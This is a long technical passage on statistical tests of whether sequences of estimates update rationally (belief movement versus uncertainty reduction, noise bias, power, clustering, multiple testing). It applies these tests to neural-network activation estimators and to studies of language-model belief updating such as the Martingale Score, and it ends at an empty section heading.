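Some questions about a network have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a circuit outputs TRUE on every possible input. An estimator that gives a probability for the answer should become more certain as it revises. If a revision changes the probability from π to π′, the movement in that step is (π′ − π)². The uncertainty at any point is π(1 − π), where π is the current probability. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) showed in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* that a rational estimator's expected total movement equals its expected reduction in uncertainty.

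The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step, movement minus reduction in uncertainty is

(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′).

The first factor is known before the revision, and the second averages zero by the martingale property, so the product averages zero. Adding up the steps gives the result for a whole path.

The equality holds on average, and a single path may depart from it. The path 0.5, 0.8, 0.6, 1 has movement

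0.3² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.29,

while its uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0, a reduction of 0.25. There is nothing irrational about this path on its own. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and reports the probability that both are heads. It starts at ¼, where the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0, with movement 1/16. If the first is heads, it rises to ½ and then goes to 0 or 1, with movement 5/16. Each outcome of the first toss is equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, as required.

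With many paths, a tester can subtract the reduction in uncertainty from the movement at each step and test whether the average difference is zero. A positive average suggests overreaction, and a negative average suggests underreaction. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the normal approximation for this test only if the total movement is at least 3. A single path can sometimes be enough to reject rationality, because a rational path that starts at 0.5 and ends in certainty has movement above 2.69 at most 5% of the time. In forecasts by more than 3,000 people about nearly 300 geopolitical events, Augenblick and Rabin found about 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty could justify.

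The test cannot detect any mistake in a revision that starts at π = 0.5, because the factor 2π − 1 is zero there. An estimator that always moved from 0.5 to 0.75 would pass, even though its revisions are perfectly predictable.

For rare outputs, π is close to 0, so 2π − 1 is close to −1 and the difference is almost exactly π′ − π. The test then does little more than check whether the revisions average zero. The revisions can also be very small. A revision of about 10⁻⁵ adds about 10⁻¹⁰ to the movement, so reaching a total of 3 would take about thirty billion revisions. Even an exact estimate of a rare output's probability leaves uncertainty about whether the output will occur on any given input, so the uncertainty does not fall to zero at the end of the ladder.

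Average activations, unlike probabilities, have no fixed range. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of estimates, however erratic, can be very likely under some process. Estimates that swing between 0.01 and 0.99 would be suspicious if the target had to be 0 or 1, but could be normal if it might turn out to be ten billion or minus ten billion. Expected movement still equals the expected fall in the variance that a rational estimator assigns to the target, so the tester needs that variance as well as the estimate. Known limits on the target also limit the expected movement. If an activation must lie between 0 and 10 and the first estimate is 1, the expected movement is at most (10 − 1)(1 − 0) = 9.

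A large set of cases can supply the scale instead. Because the revisions are uncorrelated, their mean squares add up:

E[D₁²] + E[D₂²] + E[D₃²] = Var(G₃) − Var(G₀).

If the estimates change a lot from rung to rung but are hardly more spread out at the last rung than at the first, the revisions have added little information.

### Noise that looks like overreaction

All these tests assume that the recorded numbers are the estimator's actual estimates. Suppose instead that the tester records each estimate with some independent noise: G₀ + ζ₀, G₁ + ζ₁ and G₂ + ζ₂. This can happen if a language model produces the estimates and its answers vary from one attempt to the next. The recorded revisions are

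D₁ + ζ₁ − ζ₀ and D₂ + ζ₂ − ζ₁.

The noise ζ₁ appears in both, with opposite signs. If an accident makes the middle estimate too high, the first revision is too high and the second too low. With a noise variance of s² at every rung and rational underlying estimates, the slope of the second revision on the first is

−s² / (Var(D₁) + 2s²).

If the revisions have variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, the slope is −0.25/1.5, or about −0.17. With enough cases, a tester would reject rationality and conclude that the estimator overreacts, even though the underlying estimates are rational.

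Noise can also hide real underreaction. If an estimator makes only 80% of each correct change, the slope of the remaining error on the last revision is 0.25. With the same variances, the noise lowers the covariance between error and revision from 0.25 to 0, and the estimator passes the test. With more noise, the slope becomes negative. De Silva and Thesmar (2024), in *Noise in Expectations*, found such a reversal in analysts' forecasts, where noise grows with the forecast horizon. The slope changed sign at long horizons regardless of whether the analysts were overreacting or underreacting. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying Noise in Survey Expectations*, attribute 10% to 30% of professional forecasters' mean squared error to noise.

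The table shows how independent noise affects each test, assuming that the underlying estimates are rational.

| Test | Rational result | Needs the true value | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revision | 0 | No | Less precise, but no bias |
| Revision on previous revision | Slope 0 | No | Slope below 0 |
| Revision on previous estimate | Slope 0 | No | Slope below 0 |
| Remaining error on last revision | Slope 0 | Yes | Slope below 0 |
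| Finest estimate on crudest estimate and middle revisions | Coefficients 1 | No | Coefficients below 1 |
| Variance of estimates | Rises along the ladder | No | May fall if cruder estimates are noisier |
| Covariance of two estimates | Equals variance of cruder one | No | Smaller than variance of cruder one |
| Movement minus reduction in uncertainty | 0 | No | Too high by 2s² per step |

One remedy is to repeat each estimate and average the results. In the example, averaging four attempts lowers the noise variance to 0.0625 and changes the slope from −0.17 to −0.06. With 25 attempts, the slope is −0.01.

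Two attempts per rung are enough to remove the bias completely if the tester keeps them separate. Call them A and B, and let their noise be independent. The tester calculates

Cov(D₂ from A, D₁ from B) / Cov(D₁ from A, D₁ from B).

Neither covariance has the same noise term on both sides, so the ratio approaches the slope for the underlying estimates as the sample grows. The tester can also measure the noise from the difference between the two attempts and subtract its contribution from the variances and the movement.

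If there is only one attempt per rung, an earlier estimate can serve as an instrument, which is a variable related to the predictor but not to its noise. To find the slope of D₂ on G₁, the tester uses G₀:

Cov(D₂, G₀) / Cov(G₁, G₀).

The noise in G₀ appears nowhere else in the formula. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked this method on 300 simulated runs of a perfectly rational agent whose probabilities were recorded with noise. The ordinary slope was −0.035, close to the −0.040 that the paper's formula predicted from the noise alone. With the instrument, the slope was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. The method fails if G₀ is the same in every case, or if the noise carries over from one rung to the next, as it might when a badly worded prompt distorts every answer in the same way.

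Akke and colleagues also corrected the movement test by estimating the noise from the tendency of successive revisions to cancel out, then subtracting it. This reduced the rational agent's excess movement from 0.024 to about −0.001. But the correction assumes that successive revisions would be uncorrelated without the noise, which is what Nordhaus's regression is meant to test. If an estimator overreacts and then reverses itself, the correction will remove part of the evidence of this. Measuring the noise with repeated attempts avoids this problem.

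The simplest remedy is to use an estimator without random noise. Wu and colleagues' cumulant propagation, for example, gives the same number each time. When a language model predicts activations from a verbal explanation, the tester may be able to compute the average from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible value, instead of drawing one value at random.

Even a deterministic estimator can make approximation errors that vary erratically from rung to rung and produce a negative slope. This is a real fault, because an estimator that kept its earlier estimates could have averaged some of those errors away. Augenblick and Rabin similarly say that large random swings in a person's actual beliefs may be better regarded as irrational than as measurement error.

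### A procedure for a ladder of activation estimates

The following procedure applies the tests to cumulant propagation. The target is the average activation of a neuron in the last hidden layer of a random ReLU network, and the four rungs are the estimates at orders K = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Only the last step involves running a network on inputs.

1. **Fix the design.** Choose the width, the depth, the number of networks and the tests before computing any estimates. Draw one neuron at random from each network, so that the cases are independent.

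2. **Compute every rung for every case.** Use the same weights at all four orders and keep all four estimates, G₀ to G₃. Leave no case out because its estimates look strange, since this would select cases by their revisions. Also record the intermediate values that might predict a revision, such as the neuron's m/s at K = 1.

3. **Check for noise.** Compute some of the estimates twice. For cumulant propagation, the two results should agree up to rounding. For an estimator that gives varying answers, make two independent attempts at every rung and use the covariance formula for A and B in step 5.

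4. **Test the average revisions.** Calculate D₁, D₂ and D₃ in each case. For each revision, compute t as in the test of the average error. A value far outside the range from −2 to 2 means that the estimates tend to drift in one direction.

5. **Test whether earlier results predict the revisions.** Regress D₁ on G₀, D₂ on G₁ and D₁, and D₃ on G₂ and D₂. The intercept and all slopes should be zero. Leave out any estimate that is the same in every case. Then add the recorded values from step 2, but only those that the estimator had before the revision. m/s at K = 1 is a fair predictor of D₁, but m/s at K = 2 is not.

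6. **Compare the variances and covariances.** The variance should rise from G₀ to G₃, and each covariance should equal the variance of the cruder estimate. Use the differences within each case to calculate standard errors, because the estimates at different rungs are closely related.

7. **Run the regression for the whole ladder.** Regress G₃ on G₀, D₁ and D₂, and test jointly whether the intercept is 0 and the three coefficients are 1. If the test rejects, the coefficients show at which rung the estimator revised too little or too much, provided that G₃ is itself sound.

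8. **Allow for the number of tests.** With ten tests at the 5% level, a perfectly rational ladder has a considerable chance of failing at least one. A simple correction, which Patton and Timmermann also use, is to divide the level by the number of tests, so that each of the ten has to reject at 0.5%.

9. **Find the faulty rung on smaller networks.** To learn which estimate is at fault, repeat the procedure on networks small enough to sample, and run the bias regression at each rung. If the same pattern of revisions appears there, the rung that fails the bias regression is the first place to look for the fault in the larger networks.

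## Sample size, dependence between cases, and errors the tests miss

A rationality test may fail to reject because the estimates are rational or because there were too few cases to detect a fault. A pass is therefore informative only if the test had high power, meaning a high probability of rejecting inefficient estimates.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the true slope in the bias regression is 0.9 instead of 1, and the residuals have the same spread as the estimates. The standard error of the slope is then about 1/√N for N independent cases. With 100 cases it is 0.1, so the slope typically lies one standard error below 1, and a test at the 5% level rejects only 17% of the time. A rational estimator would pass 95% of the time and this one 83% of the time. A tester who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after a pass, put the chance that the estimator is rational at

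0.95 / (0.95 + 0.83) = 53%.

For a power of 80%, the slope error has to equal about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the rejection threshold, and another 0.84 so that 80% of samples fall beyond it. This gives

N = (2.8 / 0.1)² = 784.

For a slope error of d, the general formula is

N = 7.84 · Var(v) / (d² · Var(G)),

where v is the residual and G the estimate. An accurate estimator needs far fewer cases. If the residuals have a tenth of the spread of the estimates, about eight cases are enough to detect a slope error of 0.1, although the formula is rough for such small numbers. If they have three times the spread, the tester needs 7,056.

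Economists can't produce more quarters of historical data. Zarnowitz ran bias regressions for individual forecasters who had answered as few as 12 surveys. With 12 cases, the test in this example would reject about 6% of the time, hardly more often than for a rational forecaster. Random networks are much easier to get, so a tester can use enough cases to detect errors that barely affect accuracy. With a million independent cases, a tester would usually detect a slope error of 0.003, and correcting it would lower the mean squared error by about a thousandth of one percent.

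Reporting a confidence interval for the slope helps in both situations. An interval from 0.93 to 1.07, which is typical for 784 cases, and one from 0.6 to 1.4 both count as a pass, but only the first rules out a large slope error.

### Simulated forecasts with known faults

Patton and Timmermann measured the power of their tests on artificial data resembling American inflation. Each value was the average plus half of the previous value's deviation from it, plus a random shock. They ran 1,000 simulations of 100 periods each, with forecasts one to four or one to eight periods ahead. They ran all tests at the 10% level, meaning each test should reject rational forecasts 10% of the time.

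They then added noise to the forecasts in two ways. In one version, every horizon received independent noise with 70% of the variance of the series. In the other, the shortest horizon had no noise, and the noise grew with the horizon. The table shows how often each test rejected with four horizons and true values measured without error.

| Test | Rational forecasts | Equal noise | Growing noise |
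|---|---|---|---|
| Bias regression at the shortest horizon | 13.6% | 100% | 13.6% |
| Mean squared error falls along the ladder | 1.0% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| Variance of forecasts rises along the ladder | 2.0% | 6.0% | 45.2% |
| Limit on the size of revisions, true value | 1.2% | 82.5% | 16.0% |
| Limit on the size of revisions, finest forecast as target | 3.8% | 98.5% | 72.7% |
| Regression for the whole ladder, true value | 9.8% | 99.6% | 11.0% |
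| Regression for the whole ladder, finest forecast as target | 10.8% | 100% | 66.1% |

The test of the most familiar condition, that errors should shrink as forecasts get closer to the event, had almost no power. The variance test missed noise that was equal at every horizon because such noise raises every variance by the same amount. The bias regression missed noise that grew with the horizon because the shortest-horizon forecast contained none.

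Using the finest forecast as the target, instead of the true values, raised the tests' power even when the true values were exact, and raised it more when they were noisy. When the measurement noise had 2.8 times the variance of the series, the test of the limit on revisions detected equal noise 72.4% of the time using the measured values, and still 98.5% of the time using the finest forecast.

The high figures in the table are for very large faults. A rational one-step forecast of this series has a quarter of the series' variance, so the equal noise lowers the slope of the bias regression from 1 to 0.25/0.95, or 0.26. If noise had lowered the slope only to 0.9, a test of it on the same 100 periods would have rejected about 16% of the time.

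### False rejections in small samples

Some tests also reject rational forecasts far too often. Patton and Timmermann estimated the bias regressions for all horizons as one system. At the 10% level, the resulting test rejected rational forecasts about 30% of the time with four horizons and more than 80% with eight. The test requires estimating how the errors at different horizons and dates are related, and 100 periods are too few for that.

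Persistent predictors, which change slowly from one period to the next, cause another kind of false rejection. Mankiw and Shapiro (1985), in *Do We Reject Too Often?*, found by simulation that the usual tests reject true models too often when the series are highly persistent, and that removing a trend beforehand makes this worse. This happens when today's error also affects later values of the predictor. If the predictor is past inflation, for example, inflation that turns out higher than forecast tends to stay higher for a while, which raises the predictor's later values. The regression compares each value of the predictor with its average over the whole sample, which includes the later values that the error influenced, so the error and the predictor look related when they are not.

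*Over-rejections in rational expectations models* (Campbell and Dufour, 1991) reports how often a test at the 5% level rejected a true hypothesis with 100 periods of data. Without this feedback, the rate was 5.2%. With strong feedback, it was 8.1% when the predictor kept 90% of its value from one period to the next, and 18.4% when it kept 99%.

A tester who draws one neuron from each of many independent networks avoids this problem, because an error in one network can't affect a predictor in another. The problem is fully present in a single long ladder, where someone adds hundreds of arguments, one at a time, to the explanation of one target, and the tester regresses each revision on the estimate just before it. That estimate is the starting value plus every earlier revision, so it is as persistent as a predictor can be, and each revision carries over in full to later estimates. If the revisions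 are of similar size, then under standard large-sample theory a 5% test falsely rejects rationality about 30% of the time. The slope is nearly always negative in these false rejections, so a rational estimator would seem to overreact. Testing many targets with a few revisions each is safer than testing one target with hundreds.

Campbell and Dufour propose a test that feedback does not distort. The tester multiplies each error by how far the predictor is from its average up to that point, then counts how many products are positive. If the errors are unpredictable and equally likely to be positive or negative, the count behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. But a rational estimate only needs errors that average zero. In the earlier example of tokens that an estimator cannot tell apart, the rational estimate is too high for 99 tokens in a hundred, so the test could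 reject it. The test is better suited to average activations with roughly symmetric errors.

### Biases that cancel when cases are pooled

A forecaster can be too optimistic in one decade and too pessimistic in the next. Croushore (2012), in *Comment*, a response to Patton and Timmermann, shows that test results for professional inflation forecasts change with the first and last dates of the sample. He points out that the survey could easily have started five or ten years later, which would have given researchers different data. Patton and Timmermann's own results also changed when they extended their sample of Federal Reserve forecasts from 79 quarters to 89. Three of the five rejections by the bounds tests for one inflation measure disappeared, while the ordinary bias regression went from a clear pass (p = 0.31) to a rejection (p = 0.01).

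Rossi and Sekhposyan's *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities* adapts the regressions to instability by testing rationality in successive windows of time. These tests gave more evidence against the rationality of the Federal Reserve's forecasts and private surveys than earlier tests had. Tests that compare two forecasters have a similar weakness. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu's *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* shows that if the difference in accuracy varies over time, a standard test almost never rejects equal accuracy in large samples when the two forecasters are equally accurate on average. Such a test may also miss real differences.

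An estimator's biases can cancel between different kinds of network, even when the networks are drawn at random from a distribution that does not drift. Suppose an estimator is 0.1 too low on average for shallow networks and 0.1 too high for deep ones, and the sample contains equal numbers of each. The average error is zero, and adding cases in the same proportions will not change that. Slopes of 1.2 and 0.8 for the two kinds can likewise combine into a slope of 1 in the full sample.

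Economists often have to guess when a bias changed, but someone testing networks knows each network's width and depth beforehand and can plan separate tests for groups of networks. Each group then needs enough cases. If the cases are split into two halves, detecting a slope error of 0.1 in both takes 784 cases per half. Alternatively, the tester can sort the cases by depth and run the test in overlapping windows, with a stricter threshold to account for the number of windows. Networks also change during training, so a test that pools snapshots from all of training could miss a bias that appears only near the end.

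### Biases that do not help with new forecasts

Correcting for a bias found in old forecasts should make new ones more accurate. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, tested this for many of the biases economists have reported in survey data. They started with 40 quarters of data. For each later quarter, they estimated the bias from earlier data only, used the estimate to correct the new forecast, and compared the corrected forecast's error with the original's.

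One correction used the relationship between forecast errors and the latest revision, as in Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test. It significantly improved the average professional forecast for only three of 12 macroeconomic variables, and for unemployment it increased the mean squared error by 25%. The correction for economic growth was based on past data in which forecasters revised too little, so when they cut their forecasts at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, it lowered them further. The economy then recovered faster than even the uncorrected forecasts implied.

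For interest rates, however, the same correction helped for eight of 11 series and reduced the mean squared error for the federal funds rate by about 20%. Eva and Winkler attribute this to forecasters' steady tendency to overpredict rates, which fell for decades. Individual forecasts also showed a stable pattern. People whose last forecast had been above the average forecast tended to be too high again, and correcting for this reduced errors for all 23 variables.

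A bias correction can fail on new data even if the bias was real, because estimating the correction adds an error of its own, roughly Var(v)/N for each coefficient. With 40 quarters and one coefficient, this error is 2.5% of the residual variance, so a real bias smaller than that would at first seem not worth correcting. Eva and Winkler acknowledge that their approach has less power than a full-sample test if the bias is stable, but they consider instability the more likely explanation for most of the failures.

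The same check is easy to run on networks by fitting a correction to one set and applying it to another. If the residuals and estimates have equal spread, correcting a slope of 0.9 lowers the mean squared error by 0.01 times the residual variance, while having to estimate an intercept and a slope raises it by about 2/N times the residual variance. The correction therefore lowers the error overall only if it is fitted on more than about 200 independent cases. If it helps on new networks of the same width and depth but not on other sizes, the bias is real but specific to that population. Croushore raises a related limitation of Patton and Timmermann's tests: they can show that forecasts are inefficient without giving the forecaster a way to improve the forecasts.

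### Neurons in the same network

All these sample sizes assume independent cases, but neurons in the same network may have related errors. Suppose each network supplies m neurons, and r is the correlation between two neurons' contributions to the statistic. The tester then needs

1 + (m − 1)·r

times as many neurons as independent cases. With 50 neurons per network and r = 0.2, this factor is 10.8. Detecting a slope error of 0.1 takes 784 × 10.8, or about 8,500 neurons, from 170 networks. The table gives the requirement for other numbers of neurons.

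| Neurons per network | Neurons needed | Networks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 784 |
| 10 | 2,195 | 220 |
| 50 | 8,467 | 170 |
| 256 | 40,768 | 160 |

Each network counts for at most 1/r = 5 independent cases, no matter how many of its neurons the tester uses, so the tester needs at least 157 networks. Using more neurons per network can still be worthwhile, because cumulant propagation estimates a whole layer at once. Using 50 neurons per network instead of one reduces the number of networks needed from 784 to 170.

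The value of 0.2 is only illustrative, and the tester should estimate r from the data. A neuron's contribution to the average error is its own error, while its contribution to the slope is its residual multiplied by its estimate's distance from the average estimate. If the estimates and residuals are independent, r for the slope is the correlation of the estimates within a network times the correlation of the residuals. Residuals with a correlation of 0.2 therefore don't make the slope less precise if the estimates within a network are uncorrelated. They reduce its precision most when the predictor is the same for every neuron in a network, as depth is. Eva and Winkler had the same problem with survey forecasts. Adding an intercept to their revision-based correction of individual inflation forecasts turned a modest gain into a large loss. Every forecaster in a quarter shares the same intercept,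 so adding forecasters did little to improve its estimate.

Ignoring the dependence causes too many false rejections. With 50 neurons per network and r = 0.2, the usual standard error is too small by a factor of 3.3, and a test at the 5% level rejects a rational estimator 55% of the time. Taking all 256 neurons from each of five networks would give 1,280 neurons but only about as much information as 25 independent cases. A test that allowed for this could reliably detect only slope errors larger than 0.5.

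To test the average error, the tester can average the errors within each network and treat each average as one case. For a regression, the standard error should come from a formula that adds up the contributions within each network before squaring them. Another option is the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many samples drawn with replacement from the original one. The tester should draw whole networks to keep related neurons together. Eva and Winkler similarly drew quarters first and then forecasters within each quarter. None of these methods is reliable with only a handful of networks.

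If the question is about one network, randomly chosen neurons are a proper sample of that network's neurons, and the tester doesn't need to adjust for their shared weights. The result then applies only to that network. Wu and Hilton's language models had one, two and four layers, so even a very large sample of tokens would cover only three models.

### Many tests at once

Without a correction, a rational estimator has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten independent tests at the 5% level. Dividing the level by ten corrects for this but requires more data. Detecting a slope error of 0.1 with 80% power then takes 1,331 independent cases instead of 784.

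Dividing the significance level among the tests worked well in Patton and Timmermann's simulations. At the 10% level, the combination of all their tests rejected rational forecasts at most about 8% of the time. With four horizons, it detected equal noise every time but growing noise only 52% of the time, while the best single test detected growing noise 72.7% of the time. With eight horizons, the combination detected both kinds every time.

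Tests of networks carry a greater risk of chance findings because they have so many possible predictors. If a tester tries 200 intermediate values from a cumulant propagation run, about ten will appear to predict the estimator's errors at the 5% level even if the estimator is rational. For the same reason, Eva and Winkler think some of the isolated successes in their own tables are probably due to chance. A tester can search freely in half of the networks, then test only the most promising predictors in the other half. All neurons from a network have to go in the same half, because otherwise a chance pattern in that network could appear in both.

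### Errors that no sample size reveals

An estimator that always returns the overall average passes every test of its revisions, because it never revises. Its average error is also zero. For the five ReLU neurons used earlier, it would return 0.716 every time, with a mean squared error of 0.56. That is 16 times the mean squared error of the explanation that ignored variance (0.035), which failed because its errors were predictable.

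Eva and Winkler found that replacing individual households' inflation forecasts with a constant would have removed more than 60% of the mean squared error. A tester should therefore report whether the estimates pass, how much they vary between cases, and how much of the variation in the true values they explain. If the estimator had access to m, adding m to the regression would also show that the constant estimate is inefficient.

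Leaving out part of the available information can be just as hard to detect. For the earlier target 2c₁ + 3c₂, the estimate 3c₂ would pass the bias regression even with a billion cases, although adding c₁ as a predictor would remove all of its error. If the tester has only a proxy whose correlation with c₁ is 0.1, detecting the omission takes nearly 800 cases, and using the proxy lowers the mean squared error only from 4 to 3.96.

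A test can also miss an error if the predictor enters the regression in the wrong form. Suppose the target is 3c₂ + 2(c₁² − 1) and the estimate is again 3c₂. The error depends entirely on c₁, but positive and negative values of c₁ produce the same error, so its average product with c₁ is zero and a regression on c₁ does not detect it. Regressing the error on c₁² instead explains all of it.

The mistaken forecaster in Patton and Timmermann's example uses the series' previous value optimally but ignores the value before it, which matters more. For forecasts one step ahead, the bias regression still has intercept 0 and slope 1, so the test misses the mistake. The mean squared error is 0.75 times the variance of the series, while a correct model would achieve 0.27 times the variance. Adding the forecaster's previous error to the regression reveals the mistake.

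An error common to every rung leaves no trace in the revisions. If each estimate is too high by the same amount B, then

(G₁ + B) − (G₀ + B) = G₁ − G₀,

and the revision is exactly what it would have been without the error. B can even differ from case to case. As long as it is unrelated to the correct estimates and revisions, the regressions and the variance and covariance conditions all still hold.

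Using the wrong input distribution can produce a shared error that is proportional instead of constant. Suppose an estimator assumes inputs with a standard deviation of 1, but the real inputs have a standard deviation of 2. In Wu and colleagues' ReLU networks, doubling every input doubles every activation, so the estimates at every rung are half of what they should be. The revisions are halved too, so they are still unpredictable if the correct revisions are. A bias regression against true values would have a slope of 2. When the residuals and estimates have equal spread, the sample size formula gives only about eight independent cases to detect an error this large.

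Sampling as a safeguard requires more runs when events are rare. In the earlier example of a catastrophe that requires three one-in-a-million conditions, every rung of a ladder might refine the separate probabilities but assume the conditions are independent. If the conditions always occur together, the revisions will look rational even though every estimate is about a trillion times too low. A tester would need about a million ordinary runs, on average, to see one flag.

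## What such tests have found in language models

No published study appears to have run forecast rationality tests on heuristic explanations of a neural network. The nearest studies test language models' own predictions and stated beliefs. In those studies, the network itself produces the estimates, whereas a heuristic explanation is a separate estimate of what the network does.

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) comes closer to an outsider's view. It trains probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to forecast the model's final output while the model is still reasoning. The successive forecasts resemble an estimate ladder, but they use a running maximum, which can never fall, so their revisions would average more than zero by construction.

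Some researchers have applied the economists' regressions to language models that forecast numbers. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), a model was given 40 values of an artificial series and forecast the next two. Regressing its errors on its revisions gave a negative slope, which indicates overreaction, for all six types of series. The overreaction was strongest in series where shocks faded quickly. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) used similar series and found that large models' forecasts were largely rational, while smaller models had biases like those of human forecasters. *Machine Spirits* (2026) ran the Mincer-Zarnowitz bias regression on the price expectations of language models that trade in a simulated market.

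### Simulated data with a known rational answer

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models learn rationally from examples in a prompt. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and then sees 15 heads in 50 tosses. The rational probability of heads on the next toss is 16/52, or 0.308. Another head would raise it to 17/53, and a tail would lower it to 16/53. The average of these two values, weighted by the probabilities of a head and a tail, is again 0.308. So if an observer imagines further tosses drawn from its own predictions, its prediction should not change on average.

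Falck and colleagues had language models continue lists of tosses. They checked whether the average simulated toss stayed the same along the continuation, and whether differences between later and earlier tosses were unrelated to the toss before them. They ran the same calculations on continuations from a reference Bayesian model, and counted a language model's result as a violation if it fell outside the reference model's 95% confidence interval.

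After 50 observed tosses, most models passed the test with continuations of 25 tosses, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more frequent with continuations of 100 tosses. When the data were normally distributed numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

Long continuations are a harsh test because they give a model more chances to go off track. If the chance is 1% at each step, the model will go off track at least once in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step continuations. Falck and colleagues therefore focused on short continuations and removed outliers.

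### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, moved from artificial data to open questions. They use "belief" loosely, for the confidence that a model's output expresses. If b is the belief before a step of reasoning and b′ the belief after it, they fit

b′ − b = β₀ + M·b + ε,

where ε is the part that the line leaves unexplained. The slope M is the Martingale Score. This is the regression of a revision on the previous estimate, and a rational reasoner has M = 0. With M = 0.1 and β₀ = −0.05, a belief of 0.9 rises by 0.04 on average and a belief of 0.1 falls by 0.04. He and colleagues call a positive score belief entrenchment, because beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean.

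The models reasoned without looking up new evidence, so each step added computation but no data. Raising the order K in cumulant propagation has a similar effect, so this setting resembles heuristic estimation more than most economic forecasting does.

The experiments covered six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. They used three kinds of question:

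- **Forecasting:** whether events on the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket would happen.
- **Contested opinions:** statements from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite counterarguments to their own views.
- **Paper review:** whether a machine learning conference accepted a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

Each model either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of itself. It had no special prompt, a prompt that encouraged self-criticism, or one that told it to argue only for its existing belief. For each kind of question and style of reasoning, the table averages the published scores of all 18 combinations of model and prompt. These scores measure predictability per step.

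| Questions | Chain of thought: average | Range | Significant at 5% | Debate: average | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 0.002 to 0.090 | 15 of 18 | −0.010 | 0 of 18 |
| Contested opinions | 0.102 | 0.050 to 0.146 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.057 | −0.149 to 0.103 | 17 of 18 | 0.143 | 11 of 18 |

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The three negative scores all came from paper review with the prompt to argue for the existing belief, the prompt that should have produced the most entrenchment. The paper reports an average of 0.086 for paper review, which is higher than the individual scores give unless the negative ones are counted as positive.

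Small scores can add up. If each step stretches beliefs away from their average by 3.7%, ten steps stretch them by 44%.

Reasoning can produce a positive score whether it makes the beliefs better or worse, and only the outcomes can show which happened. Suppose a model starts at 0.7 on half of the questions and 0.3 on the rest, and reasoning moves these beliefs to 0.8 and 0.2. The slope over the whole process is 0.5. If the events that started at 0.7 happen 70% of the time and those that started at 0.3 happen 30% of the time, the initial beliefs were well calibrated and reasoning made them worse. If the frequencies are instead 80% and 20%, the initial beliefs were too close to 0.5 and reasoning corrected them.

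### The link to accuracy

He and colleagues compared the scores with outcomes where outcomes were available. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A lower Brier score is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In the example above, reasoning raises the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.22 in the first case and lowers it from 0.17 to 0.16 in the second.

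Each data point was one combination of model, prompt and reasoning style, tested on more than 100 questions of one kind. For forecasting with chain of thought, the six models and three prompts give 18 points. Combinations with a Martingale Score near zero had a Brier score slightly below 0.25, while those with a Martingale Score of 0.04 had a Brier score above 0.25 (higher is worse). The absolute value of the Martingale Score still helped explain the Brier score after He and colleagues controlled for the type of question, reasoning style, model and prompt.

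The size of this effect is plausible only if the bias accumulates. If the first beliefs are rational and have a standard deviation of 0.25, a single step with a slope of 0.04 raises the Brier score by only 0.0001. Ten such steps raise it by about 0.014, enough to take a forecaster from slightly better than always guessing 50% to slightly worse.

This is the best available evidence that predictable revisions can stand in for missing true values, but it is limited. All the forecasting results are close to what constant answers of 50% would achieve, so they do not show whether the score can rank accurate forecasters. The data points are also not independent, because they share models and types of question. In addition, a prompt to argue for one side can make a model's beliefs more predictable and less accurate without the first causing the second. In forecasting with chain of thought, that prompt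 gave an average Martingale Score of 0.062, compared with 0.031 with no special prompt and 0.018 with the self-critical prompt.

The study also does not demonstrate the relationship for paper review, according to its discussion of limitations, although one figure caption describes a positive correlation across all set-ups. He and colleagues suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a measure of truth. The highest chain-of-thought scores in the study were for contested opinions, where nobody can validate the scores because there are no true answers to compare with.

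### Agents that receive new data

Akke and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a setting where new evidence did arrive. The models chose chemical and biological experiments from lists of options to find the best combination. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed three to ten experiments and then received their results, which came from published data.

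The belief here is the probability that an option, such as one solvent, belongs to the best combination. Akke and colleagues measured it in two ways. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning from each round and assigned probabilities to the options. They also inferred beliefs from how often each option appeared in the proposed experiments. The two measures had a correlation of 0.76. The analysis covered about 674,000 beliefs from 13,484 pieces of reasoning.

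They then ran the Martingale Score regression and Augenblick and Rabin's comparison of belief movement with the reduction in uncertainty, correcting both for noise. In every round, the slopes were negative and beliefs moved too much, which indicates overreaction. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. A large first move can be rational because the first results carry a lot of information, but a negative slope means the direction of the moves was also predictable.

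The models' knowledge of chemistry doesn't seem to explain their overreaction. They still overreacted in a version of the task that replaced the chemical options with unrelated words such as "birch" and "Lamborghini".

Beliefs inferred from choices gave the same result, but exploration can make a rational agent appear to overreact by this measure. If the agent tries an option once to learn about it and then moves on, its apparent belief in the option rises and falls back. The models mostly proposed combinations close to ones already tested, so exploration is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

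### Repeated answers to one question

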